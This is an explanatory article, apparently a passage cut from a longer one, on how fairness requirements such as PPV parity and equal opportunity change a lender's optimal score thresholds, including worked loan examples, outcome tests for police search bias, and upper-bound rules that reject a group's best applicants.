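# Fair decision rules that raise the bar for a disadvantaged group or reject another group's best candidates

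## Scores, thresholds and measures of group fairness

Many institutions accept or reject people based on a predicted probability. A bank, for instance, lends to applicants who will probably repay. If a law, a policy or the bank's own principles also require it to treat groups equally by some statistical measure, the best rule for the bank can look perverse. It may set a higher standard for the group with the lower repayment rate, or it may reject one group's strongest applicants and accept its weakest. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) derived both results in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, for a lender whose borrowers must repay at the same rate in every group. The results come from the arithmetic of averages, not from prejudice or unsound predictions.

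### Scores and outcomes

A score, written p, is the predicted probability that a person will have the outcome of interest, such as repaying a loan. A statistical model computes it from what the institution knows about the person. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, 60 per cent of applicants with a score of 0.6 repay. They are calibrated within groups if this holds in each group separately.

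Calibrated scores can still be inaccurate for individuals. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone. If people of both groups default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, yet creditworthy people in neighbourhoods with many defaults all get low scores. The optimal rules derived below therefore need more than calibration; they need a score close to the true probability given everything the bank can observe.

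A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome of interest, here those who would repay a loan if given one. If the scores are calibrated, the base rate equals the group's average score. Base rates can differ between groups because their circumstances differ or because the records are poor. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that immigrant communities have often borrowed informally, so bank records understate how reliably their members repaid.

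A yes/no decision about a yes/no outcome can end in four ways. In lending, a borrower who repays is a true positive and one who defaults is a false positive. A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative, and one who would have defaulted is a true negative. Because refused applicants receive no loan, nobody can observe which of the last two groups they belong to.

### The best rule without a fairness requirement

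Let α be what the institution gains by selecting someone who succeeds, compared with rejecting that person, and let β be the same quantity for someone who fails. β is negative. Selecting a person with score p then brings an expected gain of

αp + β(1 − p).

The institution should select whenever this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(α − β) > −β, and so

p > −β / (α − β).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the score at which the decision changes. In Baumann and colleagues' example, a repaid loan earns the bank 7, a default costs it 3, and a refusal brings nothing, so the threshold is 3/(7 + 3) = 0.3. The bank expects to gain 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 from lending to an applicant with a score of 0.5, and to lose 2.4 − 1.4 = 1 from lending to one with a score of 0.2. If refusals also had payoffs, such as a loss of reputation for turning away good customers, α and β would include them and the formula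 would stay the same.

The formula does not include group membership, so the same threshold applies to every group. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this threshold is also the best rule for each group's loans taken separately, and they list three conditions for it to be best. The total payoff must be the sum of separate payoffs for each person, which fails if refusing a loan to one member of a family makes it harder for another to repay. The payoffs must be the same for everyone, although refusing a loan for education probably does more harm than refusing one for a holiday home. And the institution must be able to evaluate all the decisions together, without considering how people change their behaviour in response.

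Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the single threshold as a standard of fairness because it treats equally risky people alike. Most other proposed standards compare rates between groups, and a single threshold usually does not meet them.

### Measures of group fairness

A small table of counts is enough to compute all the common measures. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives one for 100 imaginary loan applicants in an orange and a blue group. Everyone the model predicts will repay gets a loan.

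| | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a loan, repays | 28 | 8 |
| Gets a loan, defaults | 8 | 4 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 12 | 12 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 12 | 16 |
| All applicants | 60 | 40 |

The base rates are 40/60 = 0.67 for orange and 20/40 = 0.50 for blue. In the formulas below, D = 1 means the person gets the loan, Y = 1 means the person repays or would repay, and A is the group. Each measure is satisfied when one rate is the same in every group. PPV is the positive predictive value and FOR is the false omission rate.

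| Measure | Rate that must match | Meaning for loans | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(D=1 ∣ A) | Share of all applicants who get a loan | 36/60 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 |
| Equal opportunity | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, A) | Share of those who would repay who get a loan | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate parity | P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, A) | Share of those who would default who get a loan | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
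| PPV parity | P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, A) | Share of borrowers who repay | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| FOR parity | P(Y=1 ∣ D=0, A) | Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 12/24 = 0.50 | 12/28 = 0.43 |
| Sufficiency | PPV and FOR together | Both of the two preceding shares | 0.78 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.43 |

(The text of Garg and colleagues gives the two false positive rates the wrong way round. The counts yield the figures above.)

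This lender fails every test, but the failures do not all disadvantage the same group. Blue applicants who would repay have a 40 per cent chance of getting a loan, compared with 70 per cent for orange applicants who would repay. But refused orange applicants have more cause to complain than refused blue applicants, because half of them would have repaid, compared with 43 per cent of the blue.

Authors use different names for these measures. Statistical parity is also called independence or demographic parity. Equal opportunity and false positive rate parity together are called separation or equalized odds. "Predictive parity" usually means PPV parity alone, but some authors use it for PPV and FOR parity together.

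Equal opportunity and false positive rate parity compare how the lender treated people in different groups who had the same outcome. Mitchell and colleagues associate this with the applicants' viewpoint. PPV and FOR parity compare the outcomes of people in different groups who received the same decision, which is closer to the viewpoint of the lender, who knows the decision before the outcome. A lender can calculate its PPV from its own records, but for equal opportunity and FOR parity it has to guess whether people who never got a loan would have repaid. Police forces track PPV as the "hit rate" of searches, and advertisers track it as the click-through rate. An institution that wants a measure it can check has good reason to pick PPV parity, which is one of the measures that produce the strange rules.

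An institution has to choose among these measures because they generally conflict when base rates differ. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove this for every pair among independence, separation and sufficiency, unless the score is perfect or useless. A conflict of this kind lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

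A group's base rate is the average of its PPV and its FOR, weighted by the shares of the group that the lender accepts and refuses. For the orange group, 0.60 × 0.78 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.67. The PPV and FOR therefore lie on opposite sides of the base rate, unless both equal it. If a group's PPV falls below its base rate, its refused applicants must be better risks on average than its borrowers.

### Why calibrated scores do not give PPV parity

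Good predictions do not guarantee PPV parity. Even if a score of 0.6 means the same in both groups and the bank applies one threshold to both, borrowers in the two groups will generally repay at different rates. Chouldechova (2017) made this point early, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and Garg and colleagues illustrate it with a second set of invented applicants, 100 in each group. The numbers in brackets show how many repay.

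| Score | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 (16) | 40 (16) |
| 0.50 | 20 (10) | 40 (20) |
| 0.75 | 40 (30) | 20 (15) |

(In their main version the lowest score is 0.25. They note that relabelling it 0.40 makes it match the true repayment rate and changes nothing else.)

The scores are calibrated within both groups. With a threshold of 0.49, each group gets 60 loans. Orange borrowers repay 40 of theirs, a PPV of 0.67, and blue borrowers repay 35, a PPV of 0.58. The PPVs differ because PPV is the average score of everyone above the threshold, and more orange borrowers than blue borrowers score 0.75. Calibration doesn't require the groups to have the same number of people at each score.

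Changing the threshold changes which fairness measures hold. At a threshold of 0.49, both groups have a selection rate of 0.60 and a false omission rate of 0.40. At 0.55, the lender accepts only people with a score of 0.75, so PPV parity holds exactly, but 40 per cent of the orange group get loans, compared with 20 per cent of the blue group. At the running example's threshold of 0.3, everyone gets a loan, so the two groups' PPVs equal their base rates, 0.56 and 0.51.

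Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, stress that the problem persists even when the score is the true probability. They also point out that the other two families of measures, unlike sufficiency, carry over from scores to decisions. If a score has the same distribution in both groups, any single threshold gives equal selection rates, and if a score satisfies separation, so do the decisions based on a single threshold.

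Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A threshold determines the outcome for the marginal applicant, who only just qualifies, while PPV averages over all borrowers, including those far above the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a lower PPV in one group could mean either that the lender applies a lower threshold to that group, or that the group has a lower base rate and faces the same threshold as everyone else.

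In Baumann and colleagues' simulations of loan applicants, the repayment rate among borrowers (the PPV) depends on the spread of scores as well as the base rate. In one population, the groups have base rates of 0.39 and 0.60, and with the same threshold of 0.3 for both groups, 51 and 63 per cent of their borrowers repay. In another, the base rates are nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.60, but the group with the slightly lower base rate has the higher repayment rate, 65 per cent against 63, because its scores are more spread out. A lender who has to equalise PPVs must therefore set different thresholds, but cannot tell from the base rates alone which group's should be higher.

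### Maximising under a parity requirement

The lender's problem now has two parts. Writing dᵢ = 1 if applicant i gets a loan and 0 if not, it must

maximise Σ dᵢ [αpᵢ + β(1 − pᵢ)], subject to the chosen rate being equal in all groups.

Baumann and colleagues consider two versions of the problem, one in which the number of loans is fixed in advance and one in which the lender chooses it. In both, the lender may use a group-aware rule, which takes group membership into account when deciding on a person. The problem is harder with a group-blind rule, which may not use group membership.

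The single threshold was already the lender's best rule, so a binding parity requirement costs the lender money, and the lender looks for the cheapest way to comply. The requirement says only that certain rates must match. The lender can still choose whom to approve or reject to make them match, and the cheapest choice may be one that nobody had in mind when setting the requirement.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that the best rule under statistical parity or false positive rate parity is a lower-bound rule, which selects everyone above a threshold set separately for each group. The same holds for equal opportunity. PPV parity and FOR parity can instead require an upper-bound rule in one of the groups, which selects everyone below a threshold and leaves out the highest scorers. Wilms and Heitz (2026) showed in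 *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a very wide class of single measures, the best rule for each group always takes one of these two forms, whether the institution demands full equality or only a smaller gap. Their result does not cover sufficiency, which imposes two requirements at once.

An upper-bound rule violates within-group fairness, which requires every selected member of a group to have a higher score p than every rejected member of that group. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, regard selecting the most qualified people in each group as a minimal requirement of this kind of fairness.

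Within-group fairness is a weak condition. Suppose a bank sets a threshold of 0.2 for one group and 0.5 for the other. It will lend to a person from the first group with a score of 0.25 and refuse a person from the second with a score of 0.45, but it still satisfies within-group fairness because it favors the better risks within each group. A rule with a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group can therefore satisfy the condition, though it may be objectionable on other grounds. An upper-bound rule violates the condition as badly as possible, because everyone the bank refuses in the affected group is a better risk than everyone it accepts there.

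### Three meanings of "disadvantaged"

Whether a rule harms "the disadvantaged group" depends on which group that is, and the literature uses the word in at least three ways.

Below, unless otherwise stated, "disadvantaged group" means the group with the lower base rate of the favourable outcome. In the loan example of Baumann and colleagues, this is the group with the lower base rate of repayment. In the reoffending data they use, the predicted outcome is a bad one, so the disadvantaged group is the one with the higher base rate.

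In a second sense, a group is disadvantaged if it does worse than the other group on the chosen measure under the current rule. Wilms and Heitz need this sense for principles of justice that give priority to the worst-off group, since the worst-off group is then the one whose members receive the least expected benefit. Changing the threshold or the measure can change which group is disadvantaged in this sense. In the first table of counts, the blue group is worse off by selection rate, while the orange group is worse off by the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

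The third meaning is historical and cannot be determined from a table of scores. The software toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018) defines a privileged group as one that has had a systematic advantage in the past, and *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) refers to groups that have been targets of discrimination or that face structural injustice.

The three often coincide, because past mistreatment tends to depress base rates, but not always. Women have long faced legal and economic discrimination, yet in many US jurisdictions they reoffend less often than men with similar records, so by base rate they are the advantaged group. The distinction matters most for upper-bound rules. Zeng and colleagues find that PPV parity can exclude the most qualified members of a minority group when that group is more qualified than the majority. That minority is advantaged by base rate,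 but it may well be the group the fairness requirement was meant to protect.

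## When the disadvantaged group faces the higher threshold

PPV parity and equal opportunity can both set a higher threshold for the group with the lower base rate. PPV parity does so in the ordinary case, where the two groups' score distributions have similar shapes and one group scores lower overall. Equal opportunity does so only in a less common case, where the disadvantaged group's scores are much more unequal than the other group's.

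### Equal repayment rates among borrowers

A lender that accepts everyone above a threshold can raise a group's PPV by raising that group's threshold, because this removes the borrowers least likely to repay. Lowering the threshold lowers the PPV, until everyone in the group has a loan and the PPV equals the base rate.

Suppose group 0 has the lower base rate and, at any shared threshold, its borrowers repay less often than group 1's. The PPVs can match only if group 0 has the higher threshold. If both thresholds were above the lender's break-even score, which is 0.3 in the running example, the lender could lower both a little, keep the PPVs equal and gain profitable borrowers in both groups. If both were below 0.3, the lender could raise both and drop unprofitable borrowers. So the lender's most profitable pair of thresholds has group 0's above the break-even score and group 1's below it.

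Baumann and colleagues work through such a case in their population 2. The two groups are equal in size. Group 0's scores follow a Beta(2,3) distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with density 12p(1 − p)², and group 1's follow its mirror image, Beta(3,2), with density 12p²(1 − p). A repaid loan again earns 7 and a default costs 3. The share of each group above a threshold t is

1 − 6t² + 8t³ − 3t⁴ for group 0, and 1 − 4t³ + 3t⁴ for group 1.

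Putting their thresholds into these formulas gives the share of each group that gets a loan.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement: threshold | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No requirement: PPV | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| No requirement: share with loans | 65% | 92% |
| PPV parity: threshold | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| PPV parity: PPV | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| PPV parity: share with loans | 41% | 99.8% |

PPV parity widens the gap in lending from 26 percentage points to 59, and it also widens the gap in true positive rates. Without a requirement, 84 per cent of the people in group 0 who would repay get a loan, compared with 97 per cent in group 1. Under PPV parity, the figures are 61 per cent and almost 100 per cent. The bank rejects an applicant from group 0 with a score of 0.43, although it would expect to gain 1.3 from the loan, and lends to an applicant from group 1 with a score of 0.10, although it expects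 to lose 2.

The bank lends to such people because their loans lower the PPV it must match in group 0. If it left group 1's threshold at 0.3, that PPV would be 0.63, and matching it would raise group 0's threshold to about 0.49 and cut that group's loans to 32 per cent. Bad loans to group 1 lower the target to 0.60, which lets the bank keep some good loans to group 0. They cannot lower it further, because 0.60 is group 1's base rate and almost everyone in the group already has a loan. A lower target would require an upper-bound rule, which can be profitable when group 1 is small. Compliance costs the bank about 5 per cent of its expected profit, and nearly three quarters of that loss comes from turning away good applicants in group 0.

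### How often this happens

All of this depends on group 0 having the lower PPV at a common threshold. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, use a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property, which requires that the share of people at each score who belong to the group with the higher base rate never falls as the score rises. When it holds, the other group has a lower or equal success rate above every common threshold. In population 2, the density of group 1 divided by that of group 0 is p/(1 − p), which rises as p goes from 0 to 1, so group 0 would have had the lower PPV whatever the bank's break-even score.

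Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on four kinds of data: loan defaults on an online lending platform, bar exam results among law school applicants, reoffending among defendants with COMPAS scores, and contraband found on people stopped by the police. They compared Black with white people and Hispanic with white people, and the condition approximately held in every comparison. Their risk estimates are rough, since they had less information than the decision makers and could see repayment only for applicants who got loans. Still, the results support Baumann and colleagues' expectation that PPV parity will often hold the disadvantaged group to a higher standard in practice. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the groups' overall performance differs only moderately, every optimal rule under PPV parity is a set of group-specific thresholds, so the optimality of thresholds does not depend on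 Beta distributions.

The condition fails in population 1, the earlier example with nearly equal base rates. Group 1 is the same as in population 2. Group 0's scores follow a Beta(1.9, 1.35) distribution, with a variance of 0.057 compared with 0.040 for group 1. More of group 0's members have very low or very high scores, with about 22 per cent scoring above 0.8, compared with 18 per cent of group 1. A threshold of 0.3 removes the low scorers, and group 0's remaining borrowers are better on average than group 1's. PPV parity now lowers group 0's threshold to 0.27 and raises group 1's to 0.33. By the Beta formulas, the share of group 0 that receives loans rises from 85 to 88 per cent and the share of group 1 falls from 92 to 89, which nearly closes the gap.

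The spread of a group's scores depends partly on how much the bank knows about its members. A bank that knows little about them will give them similar scores, close to the group's base rate. With equal base rates and a common threshold, the group the bank knows less about tends to have the lower PPV, so PPV parity raises its threshold. Fu, Aseri and colleagues, in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, give several reasons to expect worse predictions for protected groups: their records are often poorer, they make up less of the training data, and the features that would best tell their members apart can be expensive to collect. A group can therefore face a higher threshold under PPV parity because the bank has poor data on it, even if its members repay as reliably as others.

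### Equal access for those who would succeed

Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, which can be higher for the group that an institution selects less often. Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, and the institution gains 1 from each success and loses 1 from each failure, so its break-even score is 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 20% have 0.95, 80% have 0.05 | 60% have 0.6, 40% have 0.4 |
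| Base rate | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Selected at a threshold of 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 0.19/0.23 = 0.83 | 0.36/0.52 = 0.69 |

Group A's base rate is less than half of group B's, and its selection rate is a third of B's. But nearly all the people in A who would succeed are strong candidates, whom the institution already accepts. In B, many of the people who would succeed score 0.4 and are rejected.

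The institution can make the rates equal by accepting more of B or rejecting some of A. Raising B's rate to 0.83 would mean accepting another 17.4 per cent of B at an expected loss of 0.2 each, or 0.035 per member of the group. Lowering A's rate to 0.69 means rejecting 3.2 per cent of A and giving up an expected 0.9 each, or 0.029 per member. The institution loses less by rejecting people from A, so it reduces A's selection rate from 20 per cent to 16.8, which gives a rate of 0.168 × 0.95/0.23 = 0.69. In effect, this raises A's threshold to 0.95, and the institution rejects about one in six of A's candidates even at that score, while still accepting everyone in B with a score of 0.6.

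Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, state the general result. If the unconstrained rule selects A less often than B but gives A the higher true positive rate, equal opportunity makes the institution select even fewer people from A. They trace this to high inequality within group A. The relative size of the groups matters in the example because many people share the same score. If A made up more than about 54 per cent of the population, the institution would lose less by accepting more of B, and A would stay at 20 per cent. With smoothly spread scores, the institution would lose almost nothing by accepting or rejecting the first few people on either side of the threshold, so it would always accept some more people from B and reject some more from A.

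Liu and colleagues point out that A can suffer in this way even if its best candidates are no better than B's. It can happen when A is behind at every level, meaning that for any score, a smaller share of A than of B lies above it. For instance, let 20 per cent of A have a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.05, and let 30 per cent of B have a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate is 0.82 for A and 0.49 for B. Equal opportunity then cuts A's selection rate from 20 per cent to 12, while B's stays at 30.

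Statistical parity cannot raise the threshold for the group selected less often. If the common selection rate were below A's original 20 per cent, both groups would contain rejected candidates whom the institution would profit from accepting, and it could accept more from both without breaking parity. So the common rate must lie between the two original rates, and the group that started lower can only gain or stay where it was. In the first example, A stays at 20 per cent because the institution loses the least profit by cutting B's rate from 60 per cent to 20. Under equal opportunity, the same reasoning puts the common true positive rate between the original 0.69 and 0.83. A started at 0.83, so its rate can only fall or stay the same.

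Gaebler and Goel's condition rules out a higher threshold for A under equal opportunity. If B's share of the people at each score rises with the score, the same is true among the people who would succeed, so B's true positive rate is at least as high as A's at any common threshold. Equal opportunity then lowers A's threshold or leaves it alone. Since the condition held approximately in all four kinds of data, a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group is probably much rarer in practice under equal opportunity than under PPV parity. Under equal opportunity, it also requires the institution to separate good from bad candidates better in A than in B, whereas Fu and colleagues' reasons suggest that predictions for protected groups are usually worse. But because the condition held only approximately, a higher threshold for A remains possible, particularly where the two groups' true positive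 rates are close to begin with.

### A theorem that appears to say the opposite

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, prove that group-aware rules never harm the disadvantaged group and never benefit the advantaged one. Their theorem covers statistical parity, equal opportunity and false positive rate parity. It holds for any smooth distribution of scores and also when the law allows a limited gap between groups; the smaller the permitted gap, the larger the shift towards the disadvantaged group. (Group-blind rules can behave quite differently.)

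This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result, because Yang and colleagues call a group disadvantaged if it has the lower value of whichever rate the institution must equalise. Under equal opportunity that is the true positive rate, so the disadvantaged group in the first A and B example is B, with a rate of 0.69, and B loses nothing. Group A counts as advantaged even though its base rate and selection rate are much lower. A reader who takes "disadvantaged" to mean poorer or historically mistreated would draw the wrong conclusion from the theorem.

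The theorem does not cover PPV parity and could not be extended to it. Selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates all go up when the institution accepts more people from a group, so it can help a group that is behind on one of them by lowering that group's threshold. But PPV goes up when the institution raises the threshold, so helping a group catch up on PPV means accepting fewer of its members.

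Population 2 shows how far apart the two kinds of requirement are. Under statistical parity, the bank expands lending in both groups until the expected loss on one more borrower from group 0 cancels the expected gain on one more from group 1:

(10t₀ − 3) + (10t₁ − 3) = 0.

The two thresholds therefore add up to 0.6, and they must be 0.2 and 0.4 for the selection rates to be equal. A similar calculation gives the thresholds for equal opportunity.

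| Requirement | Thresholds (groups 0 and 1) | Share with loans | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 and 0.30 | 65% and 92% | 0.51 and 0.63 |
| Statistical parity | 0.20 and 0.40 | 82% and 82% | 0.46 and 0.67 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.22 and 0.39 | 78% and 83% | 0.47 and 0.66 |
| PPV parity | 0.44 and 0.08 | 41% and 99.8% | 0.60 and 0.60 |

A bank that switched from equal opportunity to PPV parity would double group 0's threshold. The last column also illustrates another theorem of Yang and colleagues, that under the three measures they study, PPV never rises for the group they call disadvantaged and never falls for the other group. This worries them because more defaults can damage the new borrowers' credit and make their whole group look riskier.

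In Liu and colleagues' model, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. They assume that anyone the bank would profitably lend to gains on average from a loan, because the bank has reason to be more selective than borrowers' interests require: it loses the whole loan in a default but earns only interest when the borrower repays. On this assumption, the higher threshold under PPV parity harms the applicants in group 0 with scores between 0.30 and 0.44. Liu and colleagues also show that both statistical parity and equal opportunity can set a group's threshold so low that defaults reduce the group's average credit score.

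Yang and colleagues also treat the institution's information as fixed, whereas Fu and colleagues let a firm choose how much to spend on accurate predictions. They find that the firm spends less under equal opportunity than when it must use one threshold for everyone, because it can profit less from what it learns. Less accurate predictions make the firm more cautious. If lending is risky enough, it raises the threshold for both groups, and the protected group gets fewer loans than under a single threshold. Equal opportunity can therefore raise the protected group's threshold even without unusual inequality within that group. This result is so far only theoretical, and Yang and colleagues note that it assumes uniformly distributed scores.

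### What success rates reveal about thresholds

PPV parity appeals to many people because unequal success rates look like evidence of a double standard. The economist Gary Becker turned this idea into the outcome test. He argued that if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank must be holding minority borrowers to a higher standard. Likewise, if police searches of one group have a lower hit rate, meaning they find contraband less often, officers are presumably searching that group on weaker evidence.

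Infra-marginality is again the problem, because a hit rate is an average and does not reveal the threshold. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, that black drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance, and that officers can tell which. If officers search everyone with a chance of at least 10 per cent, they find contraband in 75 per cent of searches of white drivers and 50 per cent of searches of black drivers. The outcome test would suggest discrimination against black drivers, even though officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

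Even together, search rates and the rates at which searches find contraband do not always show which group faces the higher threshold. Simoiu and colleagues describe two imaginary police forces that both search 71 per cent of red drivers and 64 per cent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 per cent of those searches. One force searches red drivers when their probability of carrying contraband exceeds 30 per cent and blue drivers when it exceeds 35, so it is harder on red drivers. The other uses 30 per cent for red and 25 for blue, so it is harder on blue drivers. The statistics match because the second force can tell guilty blue drivers from innocent ones more easily than the first can.

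Simoiu and colleagues studied 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina, using a statistical model that estimates search thresholds and distributions of risk together. The average estimated threshold was 15 per cent for white drivers, 13 for Asian drivers, 7 for black drivers and 6 for Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, police searched 4 per cent of the black drivers they stopped and 2 per cent of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16 per cent of searches of black drivers and 13 per cent of searches of white drivers, so the outcome test indicates bias against white drivers. The model instead estimated a lower threshold for black drivers, 6 per cent compared with 9 for white drivers. The two methods disagree because a larger share of the black drivers had a high probability of carrying contraband.

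That reading of Raleigh is plausible but not certain. Different thresholds can produce the same search and hit rates, so the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the distributions, and Gaebler and Goel criticise the method for this. Simoiu and colleagues have some independent evidence. Stops of black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, which would explain the extra high-probability cases.

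Gaebler and Goel propose comparing both selection rates and success rates, and drawing a conclusion only when the two comparisons agree. If a bank lends to a group less often and that group's borrowers also repay more often, the group faces a higher threshold. They prove that this inference is correct under the monotone likelihood ratio property. A group facing the same threshold as the other, or a lower one, gets loans at least as often if its base rate is higher, and its borrowers repay no more often if its base rate is lower. It therefore cannot have both a lower lending rate and a higher repayment rate. In simulations based on their four kinds of data, where the property held only approximately, the combined test was still almost always right when it was conclusive.

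They applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people but found contraband in a smaller share of those searches. The same was true of Hispanic people in 32 agencies. The outcome test alone would have implied that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most other research on police searches. The combined test can still fail when one group is much easier to judge than the other. In Simoiu and colleagues' second imaginary police force, both comparisons suggest bias against red drivers, although blue drivers face the lower search threshold.

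These tests give strange results for the bank in population 2. When the bank uses a threshold of 0.3 for everyone, group 0's borrowers repay less often than group 1's, so an auditor relying on the outcome test would accuse it of favouring group 0. When it uses thresholds of 0.44 for group 0 and 0.08 for group 1, the repayment rates match and the auditor would find nothing wrong. The combined test is inconclusive in both cases, because group 0's borrowers never repay more often than group 1's. Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that the further apart the base rates are, the more an institution can raise the threshold for the group with the lower base rate before that group's success rate overtakes the other's and the test detects the difference.

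## When a group's best candidates are rejected

In population 2, an ordinary threshold cannot bring group 1's repayment rate below the group's base rate of 0.60. To go lower, the bank has to refuse some of group 1's best applicants. In some populations, that is the most profitable way to comply.

### Why only the number of loans matters

Baumann and colleagues solve the bank's problem in two steps. They first fix a target repayment rate v that each group's borrowers must meet, and find the most profitable selection for that target. Then they compare targets.

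Suppose the bank makes n loans and its borrowers' scores average v. It expects nv of the loans to end in repayment and n(1 − v) in default, whoever the borrowers are. Its expected gain is therefore

n[αv + β(1 − v)],

or n(10v − 3) in the running example. This is Lemma 2 of their paper. At a target of 0.55, each loan brings 2.5 on average, and the scores of individual borrowers no longer appear in the formula. A borrower with a score of 0.9 is worth 6 to the bank, but under a fixed target the bank can only take on that borrower together with weaker ones who pull the average back down.

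If the number of loans is also fixed, all qualifying selections are equally profitable, so the bank has no reason to prefer one over another. It could lend only to people who score close to v, or mix very strong and very weak applicants. It could also take most of its borrowers from one group. Baumann and colleagues note that most of the qualifying selections violate statistical parity.

If the bank chooses the number of loans and v is above the break-even score of 0.3, it wants to make as many loans as possible. It therefore looks for the largest set of borrowers whose scores average v, instead of looking for good borrowers as it did at first. If v is below 0.3, the average loan loses money, so the bank would make as few loans as the requirement allows.

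### The largest set with a given average

In a group of ten applicants with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, the average score, or base rate, is 0.55. If the target is 0.6, the bank can make nine loans by refusing only the applicant with a score of 0.1, since the other nine average 5.4/9 = 0.6. If the target is 0.5, the bank can again make nine loans, but only by refusing the applicant with a score of 1.0, which leaves an average of 4.5/9 = 0.5. It could keep that applicant and refuse two others instead, such as those with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, but it would then make only eight loans and earn 16 rather than 18.

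Theorem 3 generalises this. For a given target v, the best rule in each group is

- a lower-bound rule if v is above the group's base rate, and
- an upper-bound rule if v is below it.

The proof uses the lowest average score that the bank can get by selecting n people from a group, which is the average of the n lowest scorers. This minimum rises with n, from nearly zero for one person to the base rate for the whole group. If the target v is below the base rate, there is therefore a largest n at which the bank can still get the average down to v, and at that n it has to select exactly the n lowest scorers. If v is above the base rate, the same argument with the highest possible average shows that the bank has to select the highest scorers. The corresponding result for FOR parity follows from applying the argument to rejected people instead of selected ones.

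This does not happen under statistical parity, because the bank can always improve an upper-bound rule by swapping people. If it has accepted someone with a score of 0.2 and refused someone from the same group with a score of 0.9, swapping them raises profit and leaves the selection rate unchanged. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* uses a similar exchange in its proof for false positive rate parity, with the amounts adjusted so that the false positive rate stays constant. The exchange fails under PPV parity because replacing a weaker borrower with a stronger one raises the group's PPV, which the bank has to hold constant.

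A lottery would not bring a group's PPV below its base rate, because borrowers drawn at random repay at the base rate. Only a rule that favours weaker applicants can do that. Of the rules that do, the upper-bound rule gives the most loans.

### Choosing the common target

The second step is to pick the target. Baumann and colleagues try a grid of values and keep the most profitable one, but some targets can be ruled out without any calculation.

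A target below both base rates is never best. Both groups would then have upper-bound rules, and a slightly higher target would let the bank accept more people in each group and earn more on each loan. So at most one of the two groups has an upper-bound rule, and if one does, it is the advantaged group, which has the higher base rate.

When the target is between the two base rates, lowering it lets the bank lower the threshold in group 0 and accept more people there. But the bank then has to reject more of group 1's top scorers, and it earns less on the average loan. When the target is above both base rates, each group has an ordinary threshold, as in the previous section.

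### A small group of good borrowers

Baumann and colleagues' population 3 has the same score distributions and payoffs as population 2. The only change is that group 1 is now a tenth of the size of group 0. The base rate is 0.60 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 0 (0.39 in their sample). With 2,000 people in group 0 and 200 in group 1, they find that the bank should lend to people in group 0 who score above 0.37 and to people in group 1 who score below 0.84. About 56 per cent of the borrowers in each group then repay.

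Their thresholds come from randomly drawn scores. The best thresholds under the exact Beta formulas are slightly lower, at 0.36 and 0.81, with a PPV of 0.55. The difference hardly affects the bank's profit, which varies by less than 3 units as the large group's threshold moves between 0.35 and 0.37. The table uses the exact formulas to compare no requirement, PPV parity, and PPV parity with upper-bound rules prohibited.

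| | No requirement | PPV parity | PPV parity without upper-bound rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group: who gets a loan | Above 0.30 | Above 0.36 | Above 0.44 |
| Small group: who gets a loan | Above 0.30 | Below 0.81 | Everyone |
| PPV | 0.51 and 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Loans to the large group | 1,303 of 2,000 | 1,105 of 2,000 | 816 of 2,000 |
| Loans to the small group | 183 of 200 | 168 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
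| Expected profit | 3,398 | 3,145 | 3,049 |

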